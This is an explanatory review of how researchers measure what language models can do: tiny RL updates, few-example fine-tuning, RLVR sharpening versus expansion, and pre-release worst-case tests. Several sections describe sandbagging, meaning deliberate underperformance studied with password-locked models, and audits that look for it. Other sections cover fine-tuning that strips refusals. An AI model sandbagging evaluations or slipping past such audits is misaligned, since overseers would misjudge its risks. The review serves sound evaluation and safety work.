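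Their comparison, however, changes both the training objective and the source of the data. SFT used solutions from a dataset, while RL trained on the model's own attempts, and Morris and colleagues concede that SFT might behave differently on the model's own outputs. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, argues that the objective matters more. According to the post, SFT on a model's own successful answers does worse than RL even though it provides far more bits, because most of those bits are about predicting words rather than solving the task.

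Another possible explanation for small RL updates is that rewards carry little information, whatever the model knew beforehand. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning when the base model Llama-3.1-8B was trained by RL on mathematics, as the researchers had expected. Their run on the MATH dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits, and even the smallest adapter had 3 million parameters to store them.

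That explains a rank-1 adapter well, but TinyLoRA less well. Morris and colleagues' GSM8K run went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts each, for a total of 90,000 attempts and at most 90,000 bits of reward. TinyLoRA's 13 numbers hold 208 bits. Almost everything the rewards could have conveyed was therefore redundant or unnecessary, which is some evidence of how well prepared the starting model was.

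Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) similarly hypothesize that LoRA quickly adapts a model to the reasoning format that RL rewards. For about $9, they raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's AIME 2024 score from 23.3% to 43.3% (from 7 problems to 13) at the best checkpoint. But DeepSeek had already trained this model on R1's long reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the format it still had to learn.

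### A thousand examples, or one

Other researchers kept the update large and reduced the number of examples. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 carefully chosen mathematics problems with long solutions. Its score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH-500. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when they also made the model keep thinking after it tried to stop. Both papers' AIME gains are large, but their exact sizes are unreliable because the starting scores differ by ten points for the same model on the same 30 problems.

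These results resemble LIMA's, but for reasoning instead of chat, and they support the idea that pretraining matters most. When Ye and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same examples, it scored only about 10% on AIME 2024. But both studies used distillation, training on solutions from stronger models, so the training may have taught new methods.

The number of examples also doesn't reflect the work of choosing them. Muennighoff and colleagues selected their thousand from 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, hardly better than the chosen thousand, while a random thousand gave 36.7%. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) later found that 500 to 1,000 examples were enough for medium-difficulty AIME problems. On harder problems, accuracy rose slowly with more data before levelling off at around 65%,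 and a larger dataset helped much more than careful selection.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme case. RLVR on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, as much as training on about 1,200 problems. The paper attributes all but 8.6 points of that gain to format correction. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a baseline of 51.7% for the same model, which would reduce the total gain from 38 points to 22. In Shao and colleagues' tests, one-example RLVR often did not improve models other than Qwen.

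"One example" also understates how much the model learned from. Each training step drew about a thousand new attempts at the problem, so over a thousand steps the model produced about a million solutions and received a grade for each. Because the solutions varied, the rewards could reinforce whatever general habits made them succeed.

### Measuring what the model absorbed

Counting examples treats a surprising example and a predictable one alike. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead measure how surprising each example is when the model first meets it. Their excess description length (EDL) is:

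EDL = total loss on n examples, each measured just before training on it − n × final loss on new examples

Suppose a model trains on 100 answers and its loss falls from 2 bits per answer to 0.5. If the loss drops all at once after the tenth answer, the total loss is 10 × 2 + 90 × 0.5 = 65 bits, and the EDL is 65 − 100 × 0.5 = 15 bits. If the loss falls steadily over all 100 answers, the total is about 125 bits and the EDL about 75. The starting and final losses are the same in both cases, but the model needed far less information to reach the final loss in the first case.

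If a model already has a skill, training may only need to show that the task calls for it. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and one example can show which kind is wanted. *Bits That Count*, which tests the measure on real models, reports that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Its controlled experiments link the difference to whether the model had relevant prior knowledge.

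EDL has some weaknesses as a test of what the model had before training. It depends on the training algorithm, so a badly chosen learning rate changes the result. Learning the format also produces a quick early drop in loss, even if the skill itself then takes many examples. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer tokens.

### Does a small update show that the skill was already there?

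Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the finished program, not the size of the procedure that produced it. The definition of task complexity also sets no time limit, so a short program can do a great deal of computing.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned superhuman play from the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, with no human games to study. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that both are simple to describe, so the standard measures of information imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. A program containing only the rules and the algorithm would be short, and it would eventually play at a superhuman level without any pretrained model. In this case, a short program doesn't mean that the skill was there at the start. One-example RLVR similarly combines a problem, a training loop and a very large number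 of attempts.

TinyLoRA is a different case, because adding its 26 bytes to the model involves no further training. The search for those bytes has already been done. In principle, such a search could still put something new into the update. For example, 26 bytes can hold a prime factor of a 400-bit number, which may take a lot of computing to find and which the model couldn't work out for itself.

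A 208-bit update can't store even one bit for each of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set. Its contents must therefore be general, and it must work by changing how the model uses what its weights already contain. This is a good argument that the starting weights supplied most of the information, but it doesn't establish that the starting model would have solved the same problems in a few hundred samples.

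Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn the point about generality into a guarantee. With high probability, a model's accuracy on new problems of the same kind is at least its training accuracy minus a penalty of roughly:

(1 + 1/√n) × √(C ln 2 / 2m)

C is the size of the update in bits, m is the number of training problems, and n is the number of answers sampled per problem. With 5,000 bits, 456,285 problems and 64 answers, the penalty is about 7 points. Whether the skill is old or new, a small update therefore shows that the model didn't just memorise its training problems.

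Their experiments also separate the search for an update from the update itself. They first trained teachers from Qwen3.5-4B by RL with a much larger adapter, then trained TinyLoRA students from the same starting model. The students wrote their own answers and received feedback from the teachers on every token. The researchers then rounded each of the students' trained numbers to one of five values. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, with updates that were on average about 15,000 times more compressible than the teachers'. When Zhu and colleagues trained TinyLoRA directly by RL on mathematics for the same number of steps, it earned about 10% less reward.

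So a very small update can encode most of what a much larger one learned, but finding it with RL was difficult without first training the larger one. The size of the student's update is therefore a poor measure of how much work the teacher did. Still, the successful compression shows that adding only a few bits of information to the starting weights was enough for good performance.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that their training gives the model "new capabilities", while Morris and colleagues suspect that much the same kind of update changes only style. We can't settle this from the size of the update, because a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. The same 208 bits could produce sharpening or expansion, and we can only find out which by measuring the starting model's coverage.

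## How do evaluators know they have found everything a model can do?

A model's coverage depends on the prompt as well as the number of attempts, so a measurement with one prompt may miss problems that the model would solve with another. Every elicitation result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that scores 60% on a sound test might score 80% with a method that nobody has tried. Nobody knows the highest score an ordinary model can reach, so evaluators can't tell how far below it their best result is.

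### Models with a known ceiling

Greenblatt and colleagues got around this problem by building models whose ceiling they knew. A password-locked model answers well if the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. The researchers then try to recover the better performance without using the password, and compare the result with the password score:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (password score − locked score)

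If a model scores 10% without the password and 50% with it, a method that reaches 46% has recovered 90% of the hidden performance.

For the coding task, the strong model was the Deepseek-7B-Coder distilled from GPT-4. The weak model was Pythia-1B, which the researchers trained to imitate the strong model so that it would at least attempt the problems. They then trained a fresh copy of Deepseek-7B-Coder to imitate the strong model when the prompt contained the password and the weak model when it didn't.

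They built similar models for solving competition mathematics problems, explaining bugs in programs, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The datasets ranged from 3,726 to 15,439 problems, and the researchers used separate problems for locking, elicitation and the final test.

### Recovery from demonstrations

On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. A model can't learn to program from one solved problem, so the demonstration must mostly have changed which existing behaviours the model used.

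MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because each MMLU answer is a single choice among a few options, which carries less information than a written solution and is easier to memorise.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own full ability, even when trained on more such answers. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

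Demonstrations on one subject also unlocked others. Training on one branch of mathematics recovered performance on the rest, and in a model locked on both coding and mathematics, demonstrations of one helped with the other. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password, although the separate locks were less effective to begin with. But fine-tuning on a subject that wasn't in the locking data didn't help much.

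### Recovery from rewards

For tasks where nobody can write a good answer but a program can recognise one, Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning, including a simple method called expert iteration. In each round, the model writes 640 answers, the program keeps the best 64, and the model trains on those. Over 50 rounds, this recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining bugs. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solves such problems.

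The starting success rate matters so much because it determines how many correct answers there are to keep in each round. If 10% of the answers are correct, there are about 64 to keep. If 1% are correct, there are about six, and the program fills the other places with randomly chosen wrong answers. At a success rate of one in ten thousand, 94% of rounds contain no correct answer. A model locked to produce random tokens never improved, because it never wrote anything worth rewarding.

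When the researchers fine-tuned the model on mediocre demonstrations before using RL, it often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than with RL alone, presumably because the demonstrations gave RL some successes to start from.

A failed RL run is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The run may have failed only because the model's default answers were too poor to earn any reward, which left training with nothing to reinforce.

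### Why an installed skill may be easier to recover

Greenblatt and colleagues used a fairly short round of fine-tuning to hide most of the capabilities they studied, and earlier research had found that such training often makes superficial changes that are easy to undo. To see how much this mattered, they trained small, 18-million-parameter models to apply chains of simple functions to four numbers. Some models learned the task before they were locked, while others were trained with the lock from the start. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same extent, though still only a small number.

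That is reassuring, but it comes from a toy task, and locked skills still differ from natural ones in other ways. The strong behaviour in the main experiments was unusually prominent because the researchers had trained the model specifically to produce it. A single password controlled it, whereas a natural ability might depend on context in much more complicated ways. The weak behaviour was also an attempt to imitate the strong one, which gave RL some successes to build on. An ability that a model picked up from a few thousand scattered web pages might have none of these advantages.

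Nobody has trained an ordinary base model to conceal anything, so some of its unused abilities may be easier to reach than one locked behind a password. Password-locked models are most useful for finding bad elicitation methods. If a method can't recover a skill known to be present, evaluators can't trust it when it finds nothing. A method that passes this test could still miss an ability that a model learned in ordinary training.

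### Harder locks and the problem of the known password

Later researchers have made password locks harder to bypass. In a "circuit-broken" model, training changes both the words the model writes and its internal representations when the password is absent. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports that activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations, largely fails on these models. Two newer methods had recovered skills from models with ordinary locks, but neither had been tested on a circuit-broken model.

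*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests another way of editing activations on eleven password-locked models and several harder variants. The method performs about as well as fine-tuning and needs only about 40 pairs of examples. For the password-locked models, however, one half of each pair comes from running the model *with* the password. The results show that the skill can be recovered from inside the network, but an evaluator facing an unfamiliar model would have no such examples.

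*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) raises the same objection, since an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need elicitation. Its method is a fairer test of what an evaluator could do, because it replaces the password examples with ones in which the researchers write the opening words of the model's response. This recovers part of the hidden skill, enough to start looking for the parts of the network involved.

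### Fine-tuning as a forecast

Fine-tuning can also help predict what stronger models will do with an ordinary prompt. On some tasks, models score no better than chance until they are large enough, then improve quite suddenly. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning on such a task makes the improvement begin in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it begin in even weaker ones.

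They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss L, where lower is better, and described its score after fine-tuning on D examples as:

score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

B is the score of a model that has not begun to improve, and E(D) is the loss at which improvement begins. The other letters are constants fitted to many fine-tuning runs. To predict when prompting alone will work, the researchers set D to the small number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt.

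Suppose α is 1 and improvement begins at a loss of 2.05 with 1,000 training examples and 1.93 with 100. Each tenfold cut in data then lowers the threshold by 0.12, so with five examples it would be about 1.77. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.9 would expect that model to fail with an ordinary prompt, but would expect a successor with a loss of 1.7 to have some success.

Snell and colleagues fitted these curves to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, and compared the predictions with its 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tasks they tried, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true loss. They also left out the stronger checkpoints to measure how early they could have made the prediction.

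| Task | How far ahead the prediction worked (multiple of training compute) |
|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 |

This warning is useful but short, and on GSM8K one prediction failed between two that succeeded. Snell and colleagues compare it with OpenAI's forecasts for models trained with 1,000 times more compute. Those forecasts were for tasks where models had already started to improve.

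They also tried a harder case, the coding test APPS. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of its problems. From fine-tuning runs, they predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model of that size to test the prediction. The predicted threshold was only 0.15 nats below the 70-billion model's loss, so an error of 0.1 nats, which counted as a success on the other tasks, could mean a large error in model size here.

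Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning has this effect. It may bring out an ability that is already there, or it may speed up a change that more pretraining would have caused anyway. The forecast can work in either case, so it is useful for planning but is poor evidence of which abilities the current model already has.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Anyone can fine-tune a model once its weights are public. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before OpenAI released it in August 2025. They assumed an adversary who had strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar compute budget but could not train such a model from scratch. The model they started with had already been through extensive RL.

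A further round of RL that rewarded compliance brought the model's refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, researchers also trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert material. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The model remained below expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

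In cybersecurity, the original model never refused, so removing refusals could not raise its score. Training on 264 hacking exercises raised its score on professional-level exercises slightly, but within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues also tried SFT on a stronger model's successful runs, and had the model choose among several next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points. They extrapolated the pass@k curve and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to reach 75%.

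OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in either field. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

This was a serious attempt, but it gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why others might do better, including their small training sets, their simple tools and the lack of further pretraining on material that OpenAI had filtered out. The model's failures in cybersecurity also suggest that it could do more. It often wasted time on slow commands, abandoned promising approaches or gave up and guessed. Better software for managing long tasks might fix some of these problems without teaching the model anything about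 security.

### What the system cards of 2026 report

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), a document describing the new model's capabilities and risks, OpenAI calls its evaluations a "lower bound on potential capabilities", since more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different tools might bring out more. A month earlier, OpenAI had described running GPT-5.6 at maximum reasoning effort as a way "to get an upper bound of capabilities". "Lower bound" is more accurate. Maximum effort may give the best score of the available settings, but another method could still score higher.

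Refusals are a known source of underestimation, and OpenAI publishes a second score that counts every refusal as a success.

| Biology test | GPT-6 Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |

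On the last test, the adjustment moves the model from well below the expert threshold to above it, a difference of 16 of the 60 questions. Astra would have needed 10 of those 16 to reach 80%, which seems likely, since it answered 38 of the other 44 correctly. The adjusted figure, which OpenAI calls a conservative upper bound, is an upper bound only on how much refusals lowered the model's score in this run. A better prompt might also have corrected some of the wrong answers.

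Anthropic deals with refusals by testing a version of the model without the training that causes them. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives scores from such a version, an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, for several of the biology tests. This snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small share of tasks, though Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

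Anthropic also looked for deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. A grading model rated 800 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs of it, and none scored above 1 out of 10. The company calls this audit lightweight. The audit can find only underperformance that leaves signs in the text, and it can't detect the more ordinary failure of evaluators not asking the model the right question.

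Even skilled testers may miss some of what a model can do. When Anthropic asked some of its science fellows to work with a model, the fellows found they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that drew out useful information. The score therefore depends partly on the evaluator's expertise, and a specialist may get more from the same model than a generalist.

Since the full extent of a model's abilities is unknown, a developer needs some safety margin. Anthropic gets this margin by classifying Mythos 5.1 cautiously. It finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, but it applies the safeguards that such a model would require. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 on them notable. The 0.81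 is so close to the threshold that its exact position matters little, and the cautious classification avoids relying on it.

A margin can also go out of date, because people keep inventing better training methods and tools. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that this is especially difficult for open models, since a developer can't imitate everything the research community might do later. It recommends forecasting such improvements and repeating the evaluations. After a bad result, a developer can still add restrictions to a model available only through its own service, but it can't recall weights that are already public.

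### When fine-tuning reveals an ability and when it teaches one

When a single demonstration lets a model solve thousands of different problems, it mainly reveals a skill the model already had. Raghavendra and colleagues, by contrast, gave Llama-3 new facts by training it on news events. The biology training of gpt-oss falls between these cases because it removed refusals, improved the model's use of a browser and supplied specialist examples.

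Evaluators can partly separate these effects by adding them one at a time. They could first remove refusals, then give a few demonstrations of the required format, and finally train on the subject, testing on different problems after each step. Giving the same training to a model known to lack the skill also helps. If that model improves just as much, the training data probably contains most of what is needed. But a larger gain in the model being tested doesn't prove that it already had the skill, because a stronger model may also learn new material faster. The size of the weight update doesn't show whether the skill was already there either.

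For a risk assessment, whether training revealed an ability or taught it often matters less than who can access the model and how. Suppose a model scores 20% on a dangerous task with an ordinary prompt, 50% after ten demonstrations and 80% after training on 50,000 expert examples. If outsiders can use it only through a service that doesn't allow fine-tuning, the relevant figure is the best score they could get by prompting, which may be well above 20%. If the weights are public and an adversary could obtain the examples, the relevant figure is at least 80%, even if the gain from 50% to 80% is entirely new learning.

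The assessment should still report the three figures separately. Almost anyone with the weights can get the 50% with ten demonstrations, while getting the 80% requires data that may be expensive or hard to find. The 50% is also better evidence of what the model already knew than the 80% is.

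## Does reinforcement learning only make the base model's own solutions more frequent?

In Greenblatt and colleagues' password experiments, reinforcement learning failed when the locked model almost never wrote a good answer. RLVR has the same weakness because it trains a model on its own attempts. Some researchers conclude that RLVR only makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent (sharpening), while others argue that it can also teach the model to solve problems the base model couldn't (expansion).

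### One update with GRPO

Most of the RL-trained models in this debate were trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or with a close variant. The random-reward experiments on Qwen also used GRPO. The algorithm samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The larger an answer's advantage, the more strongly training reinforces every token in it.

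Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433, so the advantages are:

correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so GRPO reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

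If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0, the average is 0, and so every advantage is 0. (Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the update as a comparison of several answers to one question, and here all the answers have the same reward. The model learns nothing from the problem, however close some of the attempts came. The same is true when all eight answers are correct.

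A model that solves a problem in 25% of attempts will succeed at least once in 90% of groups of eight attempts. At a success rate of 1%, only 8% of groups contain a success, and at 0.01%, about one group in 1,250 does.

This is why some claim that RLVR can't take a model beyond its base model's abilities, but the claim doesn't quite follow, because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Training on problems it sometimes solves can raise its chances on one it has never solved, and that problem then starts to produce rewards too. Partial credit also helps. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) first rewarded programs for each test they passed, and the model eventually mastered a family of puzzles where it had failed all 128 attempts at each problem.

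Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, a paper they revised in 2026, work out what pure sharpening would do. Suppose training multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor, m, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the success rate was c, it becomes:

new success rate = mc / (1 − c + mc)

With c = 0.001 and m = 1,000, the new rate is 50%. If m is at least 1, the new rate is never below c, so pure sharpening can't lower pass@k at any k. It could also make a solution common that was previously too rare to observe. If a trained model can no longer solve some problems that the base model could, training must have done something besides sharpening.

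### Higher accuracy, lower coverage

*DeepSeekMath* contained an early sign of sharpening. After RL, majority voting over several answers became more accurate on GSM8K and MATH, but pass@k did not improve. The paper concluded that training had made correct answers more dominant without improving the model's fundamental capabilities. However, this result came from one instruction-tuned model on two tests, and the paper suggested that its narrow choice of training questions and plain sampling method might partly explain why pass@k did not improve.

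*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison on a much larger scale, mostly using RL-trained models that other groups had released.

| Task | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
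| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Only the models in the first row are base models. For the other tasks, open projects usually start RL from a model with some post-training, because RL on a base model tends to be unstable or achieve little.

Yue and colleagues gave the starting model and the trained model the same prompt, which contained no solved examples. They sampled both models at a temperature of 0.6, with a limit of 16,384 tokens in most tests, and drew 128 or 1,024 answers per problem on the mathematics tests. Leaving out solved examples may have put the base models at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why they did so well.

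With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better on every test. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points, or roughly 24 of the test's 272 problems. On AIME 2024, one trained model led by almost 30 points with one attempt but fell behind with more. Results were similar on programming and visual problems.

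A test with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers the rate on B to zero. Average accuracy rises from 11% to 45%, but with 128 attempts per problem, the base model's coverage is 96% and the trained model's is 50%.

The lists of solved problems show a similar trade-off. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a batch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

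### Were the base model's successes real?

With 1,024 attempts at an AIME problem, a model can reach the correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning. They chose problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts and looked for at least one sound solution to each. On GSM8K, they found a sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25.

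For AIME 2024, the researchers first removed problems that looked guessable because the base model occasionally got them right without any reasoning, which left 18. They then looked at the hardest problems that each model solved. The base model had seven of these. One was too ambiguous to count, and five of the other six had a sound solution. The trained model had a sound solution for four of six.

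The standard for a sound solution may have been generous. The paper prints two of the base model's AIME answers as correct responses. In one, about residents who own rings, golf clubs, spades and candy, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It later writes 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so its final answer of 73 is correct. The method is sound in outline, so the answer isn't a pure guess, but a strict teacher wouldn't give the solution full marks.

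Wen and colleagues found that the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME when measured by CoT-Pass@K, which requires correct reasoning as well as a correct answer. However, luck can't easily explain the programming results, because a working program is hard to guess.

Whether a result counts as expansion or sharpening can depend on the number of attempts. NVIDIA reported four AIME 2024 problems that its RL-trained model AceReason-Nemotron solved and the starting model didn't, with 64 attempts each. On their project page, Yue and colleagues report that the starting model solved all four when they drew more samples. Three took up to 1,024 attempts, and the fourth took 5,120.

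### The perplexity test

Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the trained models' reasoning paths already exist in the base model's distribution. Their evidence is perplexity. For an answer of T tokens to a problem x, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | x and all earlier tokens))

One experiment used two randomly chosen AIME 2024 problems, with 16 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its trained version. Each answer was scored by how unlikely it was under the base model. The trained model's answers scored at the lower end of the range for the base model's own answers, so they were quite ordinary outputs for the base model.

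Two problems are a very small sample. Perplexity is also an imprecise measure here because it averages over all the tokens, while a solution may depend on one unusual step. Suppose a base model gives each token of a 500-token solution a probability of 0.9, so the perplexity is 1.11. If one crucial token instead has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the whole solution becomes 9,000 times less likely, but the perplexity rises only to 1.13. A trained model's solution would also get a lower perplexity if it restated the question or included more routine steps, even if its main idea were no more familiar to the base model.

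The result does show that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's writing. The pass@k results are better evidence about whether the base model would produce the solutions.

### Six algorithms, one large gap

To test whether a better training algorithm would do more, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO) on 2,000 competition problems and tested the resulting models on 821 others. The base model's pass@256 on the test problems was 69.1%. They treated this as the most that sharpening could achieve and subtracted each trained model's pass@1 from it.

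The gap was more than 40 points for every algorithm. The paper's text gives a range of 42.6 to 43.9 points, but the scores in its appendix work out to 41.0 for RLOO, the best algorithm, and 45.3 for ReMax, the worst. With RLOO, accuracy rose from 10.2% to 28.1%, about 30% of the way from the base model's accuracy to its coverage. So RLVR in these experiments left most of the possible sharpening undone, though some of the gap may be impossible to close because coverage also counts lucky answers.

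The same appendix shows that coverage had barely changed at this stage. After 150 training steps, the six models' pass@256 on the test problems was between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH-500, all six were 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model. Coverage fell later, when Yue and colleagues kept training with GRPO.

| Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO | Accuracy, training problems | Accuracy, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
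|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems. The model was increasingly learning its 2,000 training problems rather than mathematics in general. A run with far more varied problems might not lose coverage in the same way.

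### Why distillation is different

Distillation doesn't depend on what the student model can already write. If a stronger model supplies a solution that the student would produce once in a billion attempts, SFT still raises the probability of every token in it. GRPO trains on the student's own samples, which would almost certainly never include that solution.

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models made from it: Oat-Zero, which Liu and colleagues trained by RL, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek trained on answers from R1. The distilled model solved many more problems than the base model at every number of attempts, and Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation adds new reasoning patterns.

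That comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because the two models learned from different problems. Wu and colleagues came closer by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset, DeepMath-103K, once with SFT and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With 256 attempts per problem, the SFT model solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six mathematics tests. The DAPO model solved fewer than the base model on four tests, one more on AIME 2024, and two more on AIME 2025.

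On Minerva, DAPO did better than SFT with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%). With 256 attempts, SFT solved 66.9% of the problems, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. DAPO and SFT used the same dataset, but only SFT could learn from complete written solutions. This fits the idea that access to solutions from outside the model explains the difference in coverage. The results also show that a model can gain coverage and still be the worse choice for a user who wants a single answer.

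### Problems gained and problems lost

If a model starts solving ten problems after training but stops solving ten others, its coverage doesn't change, so Wu and colleagues compared eight RL-trained models with their starting models question by question. They counted a question as kept if both models solved it at least once, gained if only the trained model did, and lost if only the starting model did. They sampled up to 8,192 answers per question in mathematics and 1,024 or more on most other tests, but only 256 for OLMo-2.

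| RL-trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
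| OVR-7B (images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, although most kept well over 90% of the questions their starting models could solve. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If a model's success rate on a question is 1 in 8,192, there is an almost 50% chance that it will solve the question in only one of two batches of 8,192 attempts. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses. ProRL-1.5B-v2's 48 gains and 175 losses are far too unequal to be explained by chance alone, and so are Skywork's 26 and 86. The differences for Phi-4, OLMo-2 and OVR could easily be due to chance.

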